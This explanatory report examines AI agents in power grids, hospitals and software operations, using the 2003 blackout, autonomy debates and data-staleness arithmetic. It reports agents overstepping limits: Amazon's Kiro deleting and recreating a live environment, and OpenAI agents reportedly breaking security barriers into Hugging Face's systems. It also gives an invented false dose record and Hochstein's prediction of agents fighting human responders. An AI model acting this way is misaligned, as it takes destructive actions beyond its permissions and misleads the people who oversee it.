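# AI agents in mission-critical operations: stale information, lost context and degraded running

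## What an agent does in a control room or hospital, and how a failure unfolds

An AI agent is a system built on a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text. The agent reads information, chooses steps and acts through other software. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". In a power-grid control room, a hospital ward or an emergency call centre, an agent is part of a service that people depend on, and its errors can injure them. It can act on outdated data, lose information it was given earlier, receive conflicting instructions, give a false account of events, or keep acting when the systems around it are only partly working.

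Such a setting is mission-critical partly because the service cannot stop. A bookshop can shut its ordering system for an afternoon and catch up the next day, but a grid has to match generation to demand continuously. In RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid*, Ismael Arciniegas Rueda, an economist and former energy executive, doubts that people understand what would happen if the grid failed. The situation also changes by the minute, so a correct reading can be wrong by the time someone uses it. And some actions cannot be undone, such as injecting a drug or sending an ambulance on a twenty-minute drive to the wrong address.

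In the clearest published case of a utility using agents, Duke Energy runs agents from Amazon Web Services on interconnection studies rather than on the live grid. These studies are the engineering work done before a new power plant or large customer is connected. According to T&D World's *AWS, Duke Energy Use AI Agents to Accelerate Interconnection Studies*, Amazon claims that the agents cut about two weeks of manual data preparation to hours, while Duke's engineers make all the final decisions. AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads* describes work on live operations that is still at the testing stage, with a US national laboratory trying out AI tools for grid operators in its own operating centre. POWER's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* reports that the federal government's July 2026 awards fund more work, including a "Scalable Agentic Grid Engine"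 for local distribution networks.

### The agent's cycle

An agent can take into account only what is in its context window, the limited amount of text that its model can process at one time. The window holds the agent's instructions, the messages so far and any data it has fetched. Models process text as tokens, each a word or a piece of one. The model's recall of what is in the window weakens well before the window is full, a decline that Anthropic describes as gradual. Part of the reason is that a model of the usual design relates every token to every other, so doubling the text quadruples the number of pairs it has to track.

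Text enters the window in several ways. Tools are software functions the agent can call, such as a database query, a message to a pager or a command to open a circuit breaker, and their results come back as text. Retrieved documents are texts that a search pulls in because they look relevant, such as a procedure manual or a discharge letter. Some systems index these documents in advance, which is fast but lets the index go out of date. Others fetch them when needed, which is slower. Stored memory is made up of notes the agent writes outside the window and reads back later. When the record of a long task outgrows the window, software can replace the older part with a summary, a step engineers call compaction.

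With these in place, the agent repeats the same four steps of reading, reasoning, acting and recording. In an invented example, an agent is preparing the evening drug round on a hospital ward, and one patient is due a potassium supplement.

The agent checks the chart and finds a potassium level from six in the morning. The laboratory has since measured a much higher level, but its feed to the chart is hours behind. The chart's figure is stale information, and another dose of potassium could disturb the patient's heart rhythm. The agent also receives conflicting instructions at this step. The doctor's order reads "continue" and a pharmacist's note reads "hold", and both appear in the agent's context window as plain text that may not show which one takes precedence.

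The agent has to settle that conflict when it reasons, and lost context also causes harm at this stage. Suppose the nurse in charge typed at noon that the agent must ask her before releasing anything for this patient. If that instruction has dropped out of the context window, or a summary has left it out, the agent can reason soundly from what remains and still choose the wrong next step.

The agent then sends a command to the drug cabinet, but the network times out, so it can't tell whether the drawer opened. It risks a double dose if it resends the command and a missed dose if it gives up. Degraded running is hardest to handle at this step, although the slow laboratory feed had already introduced the same hazard when the agent was reading data.

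Last, the agent records what it did. If it writes "Potassium given, 18:05" when all it did was send a command that timed out, the entry is false. The night nurse will rely on that entry, and the agent will use it as data on its next pass. A good record would at least let someone work out afterwards what went wrong. Utilities may lack such records. In *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, Wilden (2026) quotes one expert who thinks most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why.

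### The blackout of 14 August 2003

Most of these hazards are older than AI agents. On 14 August 2003, a power failure that involved no AI agents began in Ohio and cut off an estimated 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario. An official statement, *Task Force Releases Report on Reducing Power Outage Risk* (2004), called it the largest blackout in North American history. The fullest account is the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), which estimates the cost to the United States at between $4 billion and $10 billion and traces the afternoon minute by minute, in Eastern Daylight Time.

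FirstEnergy ran the grid in northern Ohio, next to American Electric Power's (AEP) system. Each utility had a reliability coordinator, an organization that oversees the grids of a whole region. FirstEnergy's was the Midwest ISO (MISO) and AEP's was PJM.

The trouble at MISO began at about 12:15 with its state estimator, a program that combines live measurements with a mathematical model of the network to calculate voltages and the flow on each line. A second program uses those results to test what would happen if a given line or power plant failed. When the model shows a line in service that is actually out, the measured and modelled flows disagree, and the estimator cannot produce a usable result. An analyst traced the fault to one such line, corrected the model, and had good results from both programs by 13:07. To make the repair, he had switched off the trigger that ran the estimator every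 five minutes, and he forgot to switch it back on before going to lunch.

No one discovered this until about 14:40. At 14:02 another line, Stuart–Atlanta in southern Ohio, had touched a tree and tripped, meaning that its protective equipment had disconnected it. No automatic link carried the line's status to MISO's model, so the estimator failed again. At 15:09 an engineer told the MISO operator that Stuart–Atlanta looked like the problem. The operator wrongly answered that the line was in service, and the engineer spent about twenty more minutes trying to solve a model that still included it. A phone call to PJM around 15:30 confirmed that the line was out. Losing Stuart–Atlanta had no significant electrical effect on FirstEnergy's grid. It mattered only because MISO could not see how precarious that grid had become without knowing the line's true status.

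At FirstEnergy the last valid alarm came in at 14:14. The alarm program had stalled while processing a single event, and new readings queued behind it until the queue overflowed. Operators cannot watch every reading on a grid, so they rely on alarms to alert them to changes. FirstEnergy had no alarm to warn them that the program itself had failed, so they could not tell the failure from an afternoon with nothing to report.

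At 14:41 the server running the alarm program also went down. A backup automatically took over all its programs, including the stalled alarm program, and failed at 14:54. Screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds took up to 59 seconds. Pens on the control room's paper charts kept drawing a straight line at the last value they had received. The servers had paged the IT staff, who restarted the main one at 15:08, saw diagnostics showing every process running, and believed they had repaired it. The alarms were still not working, but the IT staff did not check with the control room.

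Throughout the failure, FirstEnergy's system kept collecting largely valid measurements and sending them to MISO and AEP, so these neighbours could see and call about problems that FirstEnergy's own operators could not see. At 14:27 Star–South Canton, a line shared by FirstEnergy and AEP, tripped and reconnected itself. AEP called at 14:32 to ask about it, but FirstEnergy's operator had no alarm or log entry and dismissed the report. AEP called again at 15:19 with confirmation from its own equipment. The operator repeated that he had no alarms and so saw no problem. A minute later AEP decided to treat its own reading as a "fluke".

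By then the lines had begun to fail and stay out of service, each after contact with an overgrown tree. Harding–Chamberlin failed at 15:05:41 while carrying only 44 percent of its rated load. After that, a single further failure could have overloaded other lines beyond their emergency limits, and FirstEnergy had 30 minutes under industry rules to return the grid to a secure state. FirstEnergy did not know that the line was out. MISO had received a signal that some circuit breakers had opened, but its software did not yet link them to the loss of a line. Its staff worked out from the log that evening what had happened. Hanna–Juniper failed at 15:32, 26 minutes after the first loss.

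At 15:35, AEP asked PJM to prepare a 350-megawatt cut in scheduled power transfers to relieve the Star–South Canton line. Neither knew that the Hanna–Juniper line had tripped three minutes earlier. AEP and PJM were still discussing the cut when Star–South Canton tripped for the last time at 15:41:35. The task force later calculated that the cut would barely have helped, because the overloaded line was mainly carrying power to local customers.

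Calls kept coming in to FirstEnergy from staff at the Perry nuclear plant, who reported voltage spikes, and from others who asked about lines that seemed to have tripped. The operators began to suspect that something was wrong but thought it was "somebody else's problem". At 15:42 one of them told the IT staff that nothing on the computers seemed to be updating. This is the first firm evidence that anyone in the control room had recognised the computer failure, and there is no sign that he told his colleagues at that moment. One operator's log has an entry about lost alarms at 14:14, but investigators could not tell whether he wrote it then or later. At about 15:45 the shift supervisor told his manager that they seemed to be losing the system. Even at 15:56, when PJM rang about an overload on the Sammis–Star line, FirstEnergy's staff thought the real trouble was with AEP.

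The only remaining remedy was to cut off some customers deliberately to save the rest. The task force concluded from its modelling that dropping 1,500 megawatts of load around Cleveland and Akron before the Sammis–Star line tripped could have averted the blackout, but it conceded that 15:46 may already have been too late. FirstEnergy had no automatic system for doing this, and nobody tried to do it manually. After Sammis–Star tripped at 16:05:57, overloads spread from line to line faster than people could respond. By 16:13, more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had gone offline.

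This failure shares most of its features with the hospital agent's. MISO's model held stale information. FirstEnergy's control room lost context between people because operators kept separate handwritten logs, one of them worked across the hall from the others, and there was no systematic briefing at shift changes. The restart diagnostics amounted to a false account, and degraded running lasted all afternoon. The hospital case also involved conflicting instructions, which were absent here. FirstEnergy's operators faced conflicting reports but received hardly any instructions. MISO issued them no directive, and it lacked clear authority to do so under the agreements of the time.

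It is hard to say whether an agent would have done better in that room. The valid readings were spread across many displays that a person would have had to check by hand, and software can keep checking without tiring. But an agent that took an empty alarm list as proof of a healthy grid would have repeated the operators' mistake, and might have acted on it within seconds. An agent can also affect neighbouring operators. RAND describes thousands of simulations in which the whole grid's performance began to decline as more operators gained AI, because those without it struggled to understand the others' actions.

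### Four intervals

Any failure of this sort, by a person or an agent, divides into four intervals. Time to first wrong action runs from the start of the failure to the first mistaken step that results from it. Time to detect runs from the same start to the moment when someone able to act knows of the failure. Time to control runs from detection until the harm stops growing, and time to restore from then until the service is back. Counted from the loss of FirstEnergy's alarms, 2003 looks like this:

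| Interval | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first wrong action | 14:14, last valid alarm | 14:32, operator dismisses AEP's report | 18 minutes |
| Time to detect | 14:14, last valid alarm | 15:42, operator alerts IT staff | 88 minutes |
| Time to control | 15:42, operator alerts IT staff | about 16:13, cascade ends | 31 minutes |
| Time to restore | about 16:13, cascade ends | 21:03 the next day, in New York City | about 29 hours |

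The time to first wrong action (*t*ʷ) and the time to detect (*t*ᵈ) overlap, and the difference between them matters more than either alone. If someone detects the failure before anyone acts on it, it may do no harm. Otherwise, mistakes can accumulate for *t*ᵈ − *t*ʷ, which was 70 minutes in 2003. An agent that acts every few seconds shortens *t*ʷ, but its speed alone doesn't change *t*ᵈ.

The cascade ended at 16:13 without anyone stopping it, because the failing region had separated from the rest of the grid and then broken into fragments. Some fragments balanced their own supply and demand, while others went dark. People had 24 minutes to act between 15:42 and the loss of the Sammis–Star line, or about four minutes if 15:46 was already too late. Fixing the alarm software in that time would have required a complete restart of the control system. The operators decided against it because it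 would have left them with even less information while the grid was in danger. Staff restarted the system early the next morning.

Restoring power took far longer than the events that led to the blackout. Some parts of the United States waited four days for power, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. The New York figure comes from the federal outage table, as reproduced in Secure the Grid (2019), and covers only Con Edison's 3.1 million customers.

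These lengths all depend on when the clock starts, and 14:14 is open to dispute. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), a separate investigation by the industry's own reliability body, NERC, does not count "the alarm processor failed" as a cause. It looks instead to what people and organisations had decided, or failed to do, beforehand. The record gives that view some support, since FirstEnergy's alarms had failed before and its control software had last had a major update in 1998. Counting from 14:14 shows how fast a control room responded, but not who should have prevented the failure. On the hospital ward, the time to detect might be most of a day if counted from when the laboratory feed fell behind, but it might be only a few minutes if counted from the dose.

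## Three views on how much agents should be allowed to do

What an agent may do without asking partly determines how much harm builds up before anyone detects a failure. Views on how much to allow fall roughly into three groups. In the first, advice only, the agent reads, analyses and recommends, and a person takes every action. In the second, limited action, the agent may act, but only within limits enforced by something outside it. In the third, agent first, the agent responds to a problem before any person does, and calls someone when it needs help.

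On the hospital ward in the earlier example, an advice-only agent would list the evening's doses and leave the nurse to open the drug cabinet. A limited-action agent could open the cabinet, but the cabinet's software might not release potassium without a recent laboratory result or a nurse's confirmation. An agent-first system would run the whole drug round and page the nurse if something looked wrong. A nurse cannot take back a dose, but the main arguments for agent-first systems come from people who run software services, where engineers can often reverse a bad change within minutes.

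### Advice only

The strongest official support for limiting agents to giving advice comes from CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, wrote it with Australia's cyber security centre and seven other agencies from the United States, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Operational technology (OT) means the computers that monitor or control physical equipment, such as the controllers in a power station or a dam.

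The agencies write that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments". Their reasons are that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions on its own in industrial settings, and that it can hallucinate, producing plausible but false answers or data. They add that tighter links between automated actions raise the risk of a cascading failure, and that false information could leave operators running equipment in unsafe conditions.

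The agencies use "safety" to mean only functional safety, which concerns whether equipment could physically harm people or property. Their sentence therefore does not cover a language model that drafts a repair budget. The wording "almost certainly should not" is also weaker than a ban, and the agencies state that following the guidance is voluntary.

The passages on oversight start from the principle that "humans are responsible for functional safety". The agencies want operators and engineers involved in decisions, especially critical ones, partly because people catch errors and know things about the plant that the software does not. They also argue that taking part keeps operators trained for an emergency, since heavy reliance on AI can erode manual skills. Both of their worked examples concern software that predicts when a machine will need maintenance. In the more detailed one, the software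 can read the plant's data but cannot change anything, and it only makes recommendations.

Other passages leave room for AI to act. The agencies tell owners to "limit active control of OT infrastructure by AI without a human in the loop", which stops short of forbidding it. They urge caution with AI that directly influences control, because problems can escalate before operators notice. Where AI changes control logic, the rules by which equipment runs, they recommend building in points where a person must step in. A safety threshold, a second sensor's reading or a change in the equipment's state could trigger that step. They also want owners to set performance thresholds below which a system returns to non-AI control, and to provide failsafes that revert to conventional automation or manual operation. Most of this advice would be of little use if AI never took part in control.

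AI already has a modest role in industrial control. The agencies describe the layers of an industrial network, from the sensors on the machinery up to the company's business systems. They note that some modern controllers near the bottom run small predictive models to balance loads or hold a known safe state. Language models are typically used at the top, perhaps on data exported from the plant.

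As written, then, the guidance supports the advice-only view for language models and safety decisions, and the limited-action view for much of the rest. The NSA (2025), the US signals-intelligence agency and a co-author of the guidance, summarised it similarly in its announcement. It asked owners to put a person in the loop for critical decisions, rather than for all of them, and to adopt AI only where clear benefits outweigh the risks. Neither the guidance nor the announcement supports the agent-first view for physical equipment.

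The guidance also describes a way to enforce an advice-only limit. Owners can send a copy of the data from the control network to the AI system without giving that system a persistent connection back in. An agent working from the copy could be wrong about whether a circuit breaker is open, but it would have no way to open one, which is a firmer barrier than an instruction not to.

Even so, it does not protect against bad advice. The agencies' concern about hallucination applies to recommendations as much as to commands, and they warn that false alarms from AI can distract operators and cause further errors. If an agent had confidently given FirstEnergy's operators a false summary in 2003, it would have made matters worse even without operating any equipment.

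Grid operators use AI in this advisory way today. In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, describes machine learning as decision support. The software offers insights and recommendations in real time, and operators make the decisions. Machine learning here covers more than agents and includes much simpler forecasting programs. Duke Energy divides the work the same way in its interconnection studies.

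ERCOT argues for these tools partly on the basis of speed, which is usually the argument against limiting agents to advice. A person who has to read, check and carry out every recommendation may be too slow, as people were in the last minutes of the 2003 blackout. But automatically cutting off some customers, the safeguard that FirstEnergy lacked, is also faster and doesn't require an agent or a language model. CISA and its partners advise owners to consider whether an established technology would do the job before turning to AI, and point out that AI may not meet the strict timing that some equipment needs.

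### Limited action

Supporters of limited action accept that agents will make mistakes and try to restrict which ones can reach the equipment. They can do this because a language model produces only text. To open a valve, an agent writes a request that another program has to carry out. That program can first check that the agent has permission to use this tool on this valve, that the requested setting is within an allowed range, and that a named person has approved the action if the rules require it. If a check fails, the program can refuse the request or move the equipment to a safe state, which engineers have chosen in advance as the least harmful condition to stop in.

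These checks run outside the model, so they still apply if the agent loses or misinterprets an instruction. In the ward example, the nurse's noon request had no such protection because it existed only as text in the agent's context window. If she had been able to set the same rule in the cabinet's software, it would have applied even if the agent lost her request.

LeadDev, a publication for software engineering managers, describes this kind of control for agents that help to run live services. A program called a policy engine halts or modifies any plan that breaks a listed prohibition, such as a ban on deleting databases. LeadDev also recommends introducing agents in stages. At first, they receive the same information as the engineers and propose fixes without applying them. Their proposals must prove reliable before the agents move to a phase that combines their decisions with those of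 people.

The power industry's main effort to define such limits is at an early stage. T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities* reports on SAFERai.power, a project of the Electric Power Research Institute, which does research for utilities. The project will produce a framework covering failure modes, levels of autonomy, guardrails and tiers of use, along with evidence templates and an open-source risk assessment toolkit. Arshad Mansoor, the institute's president, says AI can transform the power system "only if we make it trustworthy in the real world".

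More than 25 organisations have joined as founding members, including Duke Energy, NERC, and both reliability coordinators from the 2003 blackout, MISO and PJM. Microsoft and the chipmaker NVIDIA, which sell the technology, are also members. Jim Robb, who heads NERC, has been cautious, saying it will be critical to understand both the benefits and the risks. Membership commits none of them to a particular degree of autonomy, but a framework with levels and tiers makes sense only to people who expect the right degree to vary from task to task.

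That flexibility is the best argument for limited action. A utility can decide whether to trust an agent with each task, rather than whether to trust agents in general. It can let an agent reschedule a routine inspection, which is easy to undo, but require a person's approval before the same agent switches a line that supplies a hospital.

US grid operators already have to enforce one kind of external limit, on who can reach their control systems. NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards govern access to important grid computers and to sensitive information about them. According to *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings*, the consultancy Ampyx Cyber's summary of an October 2026 report, federal auditors found over the previous year that companies were increasingly embedding AI tools in networks that fall under these standards. The companies generally had the tools under control but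 differed in how they handled the tools' access.

However, a limit catches only the errors its designers thought of. The evening potassium dose would pass a gate that checked for the right patient, a permitted amount and a doctor's order. Only a rule about the age of the laboratory result would stop it. Approval by a person can catch errors that no one wrote a rule for, but the nurse who approves may be relying on the agent's description of the case. She then has much the same problem as when the agent only gives advice, but does less of the work herself.

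### Agent first

The boldest case for agents comes from software operations, where engineers take turns being on call in case a service fails at night or at the weekend. In *On-Call Is Now Theatre* (2026), Boris Tane, a software engineer, calls this rotation an admission that nobody trusts software to run by itself. He is building Polylane, a product based on the alternative he proposes, so he has a commercial interest in the argument.

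Tane starts from the scarcity of human attention. Engineers set an alarm's threshold high because a false alarm wakes somebody up. He argues that the whole alerting system exists to ration attention, calling it "a rationing mechanism for eyeballs", so alert fatigue, in which people stop taking frequent alarms seriously, is not just a fault that better settings could cure. If an agent could investigate an alarm for almost nothing, a company would want far more alarms. It could look into a queue slightly longer than usual for the day of the week, or responses that had become 3 percent slower, before either grew into an outage.

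He adds that agents now write most new code, so production systems change faster than people can work out what broke. He proposes a loop in which thousands of cheap automatic checks feed an agent, which closes false alarms and records its reasons. For a real problem, the agent tests several explanations in parallel. If it can fix the fault, it runs an automated procedure or writes a code change. Otherwise, it pages an engineer with the evidence it has gathered. He argues that people should be called only for something "genuinely novel".

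His proposal keeps more human control than its title suggests. Code changes go to an engineer, who reads the evidence and says "yes or no", so that branch of the loop has an approval gate. The setup he recommends for getting started is closer still to advice only. He suggests that a team pick its noisiest alarm, give an agent read-only access to the relevant data, and have it post its diagnosis before any engineer looks. After two weeks, the team counts how often an engineer reached a conclusion the agent had missed.

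That trial is safe and easy to run, but it is a weak test of whether an agent should act. The alarm that everyone ignores is presumably almost always false. If it fires 100 times and only two are real, an agent that answers "false alarm" every time will agree with the engineers on 98 of them. The count also doesn't show what the agent would have done to the live system in the two real cases.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has gone further than a trial. In *Claude on call*, Anthropic engineer Sachin Malhotra describes several months with Claude as first responder for the systems that automatically test and release the company's code. Claude watches the alarm channels and follows written rules about when to page someone, such as when more than 2 percent of requests fail for over five minutes outside a known release period. When an incident opens, one agent sends others to search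 logs, performance data and recent changes in parallel. Claude posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after the incident opens, and in the fastest cases it has named the cause within four.

People still carry out many of the repairs. When a colleague reported one evening that about 44 tests were not running, Claude traced the problem to a feature switched on that morning and judged it safe to switch off. Malhotra asked the colleague to do so, and three minutes later Claude confirmed that the tests were back to normal. Claude most often helps with a repair by proposing a code change, which the engineer on call reviews, and every change needs approval before it joins the main code. A separate agent does act alone. It uses Malhotra's permissions to release new features to a growing share of traffic, and withdraws them if something goes wrong.

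Anthropic sells the product involved, and the article also serves as instructions for customers. It gives figures for how fast Claude's first analyses arrive but not for how often they are right, and Malhotra concedes that Claude is not always right the first time. His account is good evidence that an agent can take over the first stage of an investigation. It is weaker evidence about unsupervised repair, which Anthropic limits to adjusting features that engineers built to be easy to switch off.

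By the end of 2026 vendors were offering agents for the coordinating role as well. Stevens (2026), in *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow*, reports on a product that the company NeuBird launched in December at re:Invent, Amazon's cloud conference. Its agent acts as the incident commander, the person who directs everyone working on an outage, and brings people in when human judgement is needed. Venkat Ramakrishnan, NeuBird's president, bases his case for this on staffing. He says some customers were receiving millions of alerts a day, and one had a chat channel of 900 people just to sort incidents, while the teams responsible had stayed the same size or shrunk.

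Ramakrishnan also says the agent can find a security fix, build it and install it in "milliseconds to seconds", under the customer's policies, approvals and gates. No person can review a change in milliseconds, so the customer must approve changes in advance or have other software check them. The product would then be agent first in how it responds and limited action in what it may change. Stevens was reporting an interview with the seller, so the speeds are claims rather than measurements.

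Emergency call centres have a staffing problem. Roxy Van Gundy, who directs the emergency communications centre in Lyon County, Kansas, says that people do not want to do the work and that some shifts keep staff at their desks for 12 hours. Companies now sell voice agents that take routine calls so that people with real emergencies reach a call-taker sooner.

One of these companies, Prepared, is agent first on minor complaints but close to advice only on emergency calls. Its founder, Michael Chime, says in *Can AI Help Save Lives?* that the software completely takes over noise complaints, parking tickets and similar matters. On emergency calls it is a "co-pilot" that transcribes, translates, summarises and helps with entries in the dispatch system, while a person handles the caller. The piece was published by a16z, a venture capital firm that has invested in Prepared.

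Routine calls can be hard to tell from urgent ones. A caller who complains about shouting next door may be hearing an assault. If software decides which calls are routine, it makes a safety decision on every call, including those it passes to a person. Having a call-taker decide instead saves less labour. The strength of the staffing argument therefore depends on how often calls are sorted wrongly, and on whether callers the software has misjudged can still reach a person.

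Lorin Hochstein, who writes about how complex software fails, replied to Tane a day later in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026). He accepts that some teams will do what Tane proposes and that their agents will fix many incidents, but his objection is about the incidents they won't fix. He treats operations as a control problem and cites Ashby's law, a principle from cybernetics (the study of control systems) that a controller must be more complex the more conditions it has to handle. Agents are complex enough to handle many kinds of faults, but that complexity also makes it hard for people to predict what they will do.

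Tane expects an agent that cannot handle a problem to page an engineer. Hochstein worries that it will attempt a repair instead and make things worse. People would arrive only after several failed attempts. They would face a fault that was too difficult for the agents, in a system the agents had since altered, and they might have to fight agents that were still trying to repair it. Hochstein compares this with the crash of Air France flight 447 and the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, in which complex control systems behaved unexpectedly and contributed to the outcome. He also points to the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke through internal security barriers and into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. He concludes from it that agents pursue a goal in ways no colleague would think reasonable.

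Hochstein is making a prediction, and he gives no example of the exact sequence he fears. But he has identified the assumption Tane's scheme depends on, that an agent knows when it has met a problem it cannot solve. The 2003 blackout gives some reason to doubt that assumption, since FirstEnergy's operators went over an hour without knowing they needed help.

The two men can agree about how well agents usually perform and still disagree about using them, as some simple arithmetic shows. Suppose an agent saves *h* hours of work on each incident it handles well, and makes a fraction *q* of incidents worse at an extra cost of *C* hours each. On average it is worth having if

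(1 − *q*) × *h* > *q* × *C*

If an agent saves one hour on each of 999 incidents and makes one other incident worse, it saves time overall as long as the harm from the bad one, *C*, amounts to less than 999 hours. Many software companies might accept that risk. Hochstein argues that *C* is larger than people assume, because the agent's own actions make the remaining problem harder to understand. In a hospital, *C* includes injuries, which nobody can offset against hours saved, so a good record on software incidents would not settle whether an agent should be allowed to act there.

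### The dispute over Amazon's Kiro outage

In December 2025 Amazon had a small outage of roughly the kind at issue here, and people inside and outside the company still disagree about the cause. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* relays a *Financial Times* report based on four people familiar with the matter. Engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, had allowed its coding agent Kiro to make certain changes. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", the whole setup in which the software ran, and a service for customers was interrupted for 13 hours.

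Several employees told the newspaper about a second incident involving another Amazon tool, Q Developer. A senior employee said that engineers had let the agent "resolve an issue without intervention", and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". The newspaper also reported that AWS treated the tools as an extension of the engineer using them and gave them the same permissions. In both cases, the engineer did not need the second person's approval that AWS would normally require.

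Amazon rejected this account in February 2026. GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools* calls the public rebuttal unusually pointed. Amazon attributed the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The error was in a role, a set of permissions attached to an account, and Amazon argued that any developer tool or manual action could have led to the same result. The interruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which helps customers track their spending, in a single region, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about it.

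The company also called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". According to The Decoder, its earlier reply to the newspaper had said only that the second incident did not touch a "customer facing AWS service". Both statements can be true if the second incident stayed inside the company, but the later one gives readers much less reason to suspect that anything happened.

The two sides are largely answering different questions. The role explains why Kiro was able to delete the environment, but the employees were asking why it did. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same permissions could have done the same damage, though most would hesitate to delete a live system in order to change it. Amazon says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools. To settle the point, it would have to publish error rates for comparable changes made with and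 without AI tools.

Amazon blames the outcome on the permissions, which is in effect an argument for limiting what agents can do. Its remedy also limits them. AWS made peer review mandatory for access to its live production systems, which puts a second person between an agent and the service it might delete. Amazon also stresses that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. But users configure which actions it may take, so that protection depends on their choices.

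The episode is still uncomfortable for supporters of limited action, because few companies have more experience with access controls than AWS, and it got this one wrong. The shared permissions are a further weakness, because an agent that works under an engineer's identity gets all of the engineer's privileges, including those it doesn't need. CISA and its partners recommend logging an AI system under its own identity, separate from those of users and ordinary machines, which at least lets investigators see who did what. The arrangement is not unique to Amazon, since Anthropic's feature-release agent also works with its creator's permissions.

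### Which legal duties apply

The law mostly regulates the service and has few rules about the agent. Whatever tools they use, US power companies must meet NERC's reliability standards, which the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) enforces. Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For AI Deployment In The Power Sector* (2026) notes that regulators can penalise unintentional violations as well as intentional ones. It is unclear whether a company faces the same enforcement for a violation caused by an AI system's decision as for one caused by a person's. NERC's CIP standards also require companies to control changes to important systems and assess them for weaknesses. That may be hard if a model is updated often or works with little supervision.

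As of August 2026, no state utility commission had issued rules specifically for AI in utility operations, according to Mondaq. Only Arizona's had opened a formal inquiry, and it expected to hold a workshop in October.

The European Union has written such rules but postponed them. Its AI Act treats several relevant uses as high-risk, including AI that serves as a safety component in the supply of electricity, gas or water, and AI that sorts emergency calls or patients needing urgent care. The duties for high-risk uses include human oversight and record-keeping. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The first date applies to the uses above, and the second applies to AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such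 as medical devices. Until then, a European hospital or utility that deploys an agent must rely mainly on its sector's older rules.

### Where the views part

Some of the disagreement is about how much risk is acceptable, which no experiment can settle. Much of the rest turns on matters of fact:

- Can an agent, or the software around it, tell that its information is out of date? An agent that acts first has the least time to find out.
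- Do instructions such as "ask before acting" survive a long task or a change of shift? If they often fail to, only limits outside the agent can be relied on.
- When instructions conflict, does the agent follow the person with the authority to decide, and does it stop if it cannot tell who that is?
- How often does an agent give a false account of events, and do people notice? Advice only and approval gates both leave a person to judge on the strength of what the agent reports.
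- Does an agent recognise a problem it cannot solve? Tane's scheme needs it to, and Hochstein expects that sooner or later it won't.
- Is there a safe state for the task in question, and can the agent or a simpler fallback controller reach it when data, networks or the model fail?
- How long does it take to detect an agent's mistake, and how much further can the agent go in that time?
- Can a person who has been supervising an agent take over from it quickly enough to prevent harm?

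## Can an agent tell that its information is out of date?

An agent cannot tell how old a value is from the value alone. A potassium level of 3.1 looks the same in the context window whether the laboratory measured it ten minutes ago or at six that morning. To recognise that a value is out of date, the agent needs a timestamp, newer information that contradicts the value, or a chance to read it again from the source. Which of these helps depends on how the information became stale.

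A feed can lag, like the one from the laboratory to the hospital ward, or freeze, like the one behind the paper charts in FirstEnergy's control room. The agent sees nothing that contradicts the old value, because the new one has not arrived, and reading the feed again returns the same wrong value.

A document, such as an equipment manual, can go out of date when the system it describes changes and nobody revises the text. All the software is still working normally, so the agent gets no error message.

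The agent's memory can also be out of date, as when a note it made in an earlier session describes something that has since changed. In this case, the agent has often received the newer fact too and could work out which one to use.

Finally, a fact can change between the check and the action. An agent reads that a bed is free, spends a minute planning a transfer, and waits several more for a nurse to approve it. Meanwhile another patient takes the bed, so the transfer is wrong even though the bed was free when the agent checked.

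### How fast information goes stale

The risk depends on the age of the information and on how often the thing it describes changes. If changes come at random but at a steady average rate, the chance that a value is out of date is

P(stale) = 1 − exp(−age / *T*)

where *T* is the mean time between changes. The exponential term is the chance that nothing has changed yet.

Suppose the status of a bed in a busy emergency department changes every 30 minutes on average, counting cleaning and reservations. A status that is 10 minutes old is then wrong 28 percent of the time, because 1 − exp(−10/30) is 0.28. Solving the formula for age gives a freshness limit, the greatest age at which an agent may still use a piece of data for a given action:

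freshness limit = −*T* × ln(1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the chance of error that the hospital will tolerate, and ln is the natural logarithm. A tolerance of 5 percent allows about 1.5 minutes. The same bed status needs different limits for different actions, as these invented tolerances show:

| Use of the bed status | Tolerated chance of error | Freshness limit |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how busy the department is | 20% | 6.7 minutes |
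| Suggest a bed to a nurse, who will look at it first | 5% | 1.5 minutes |
| Send a patient to the bed with no further check | 1% | 18 seconds |

The same arithmetic applies to documents over longer periods. If a procedure changes every two years on average, a page that nobody has checked for six months has a 22 percent chance of being wrong.

The model assumes that the value was correct at the start, that the agent knows the value's true age, that changes arrive independently at a constant rate, and that any change makes the old value permanently wrong. Hospital beds violate several of these assumptions. Discharges tend to cluster, so a ten-minute-old status is more likely to be wrong at some hours than at others. A bed can also become occupied and then free again, which makes an old status correct by chance. For a bed that switches between two states at the same average rate in both directions,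 the chance of error after 10 minutes is 24 percent rather than 28, and it never exceeds 50 percent.

Other departures from the model raise the chance of error. Agents often rely on several facts at once. If a plan depends on five beds that change independently, and each status is 10 minutes old, the chance that at least one is wrong is 81 percent. An agent looking for a free bed also chooses from the beds that look free to everyone else, so the bed it picks is more likely than average to have been taken.

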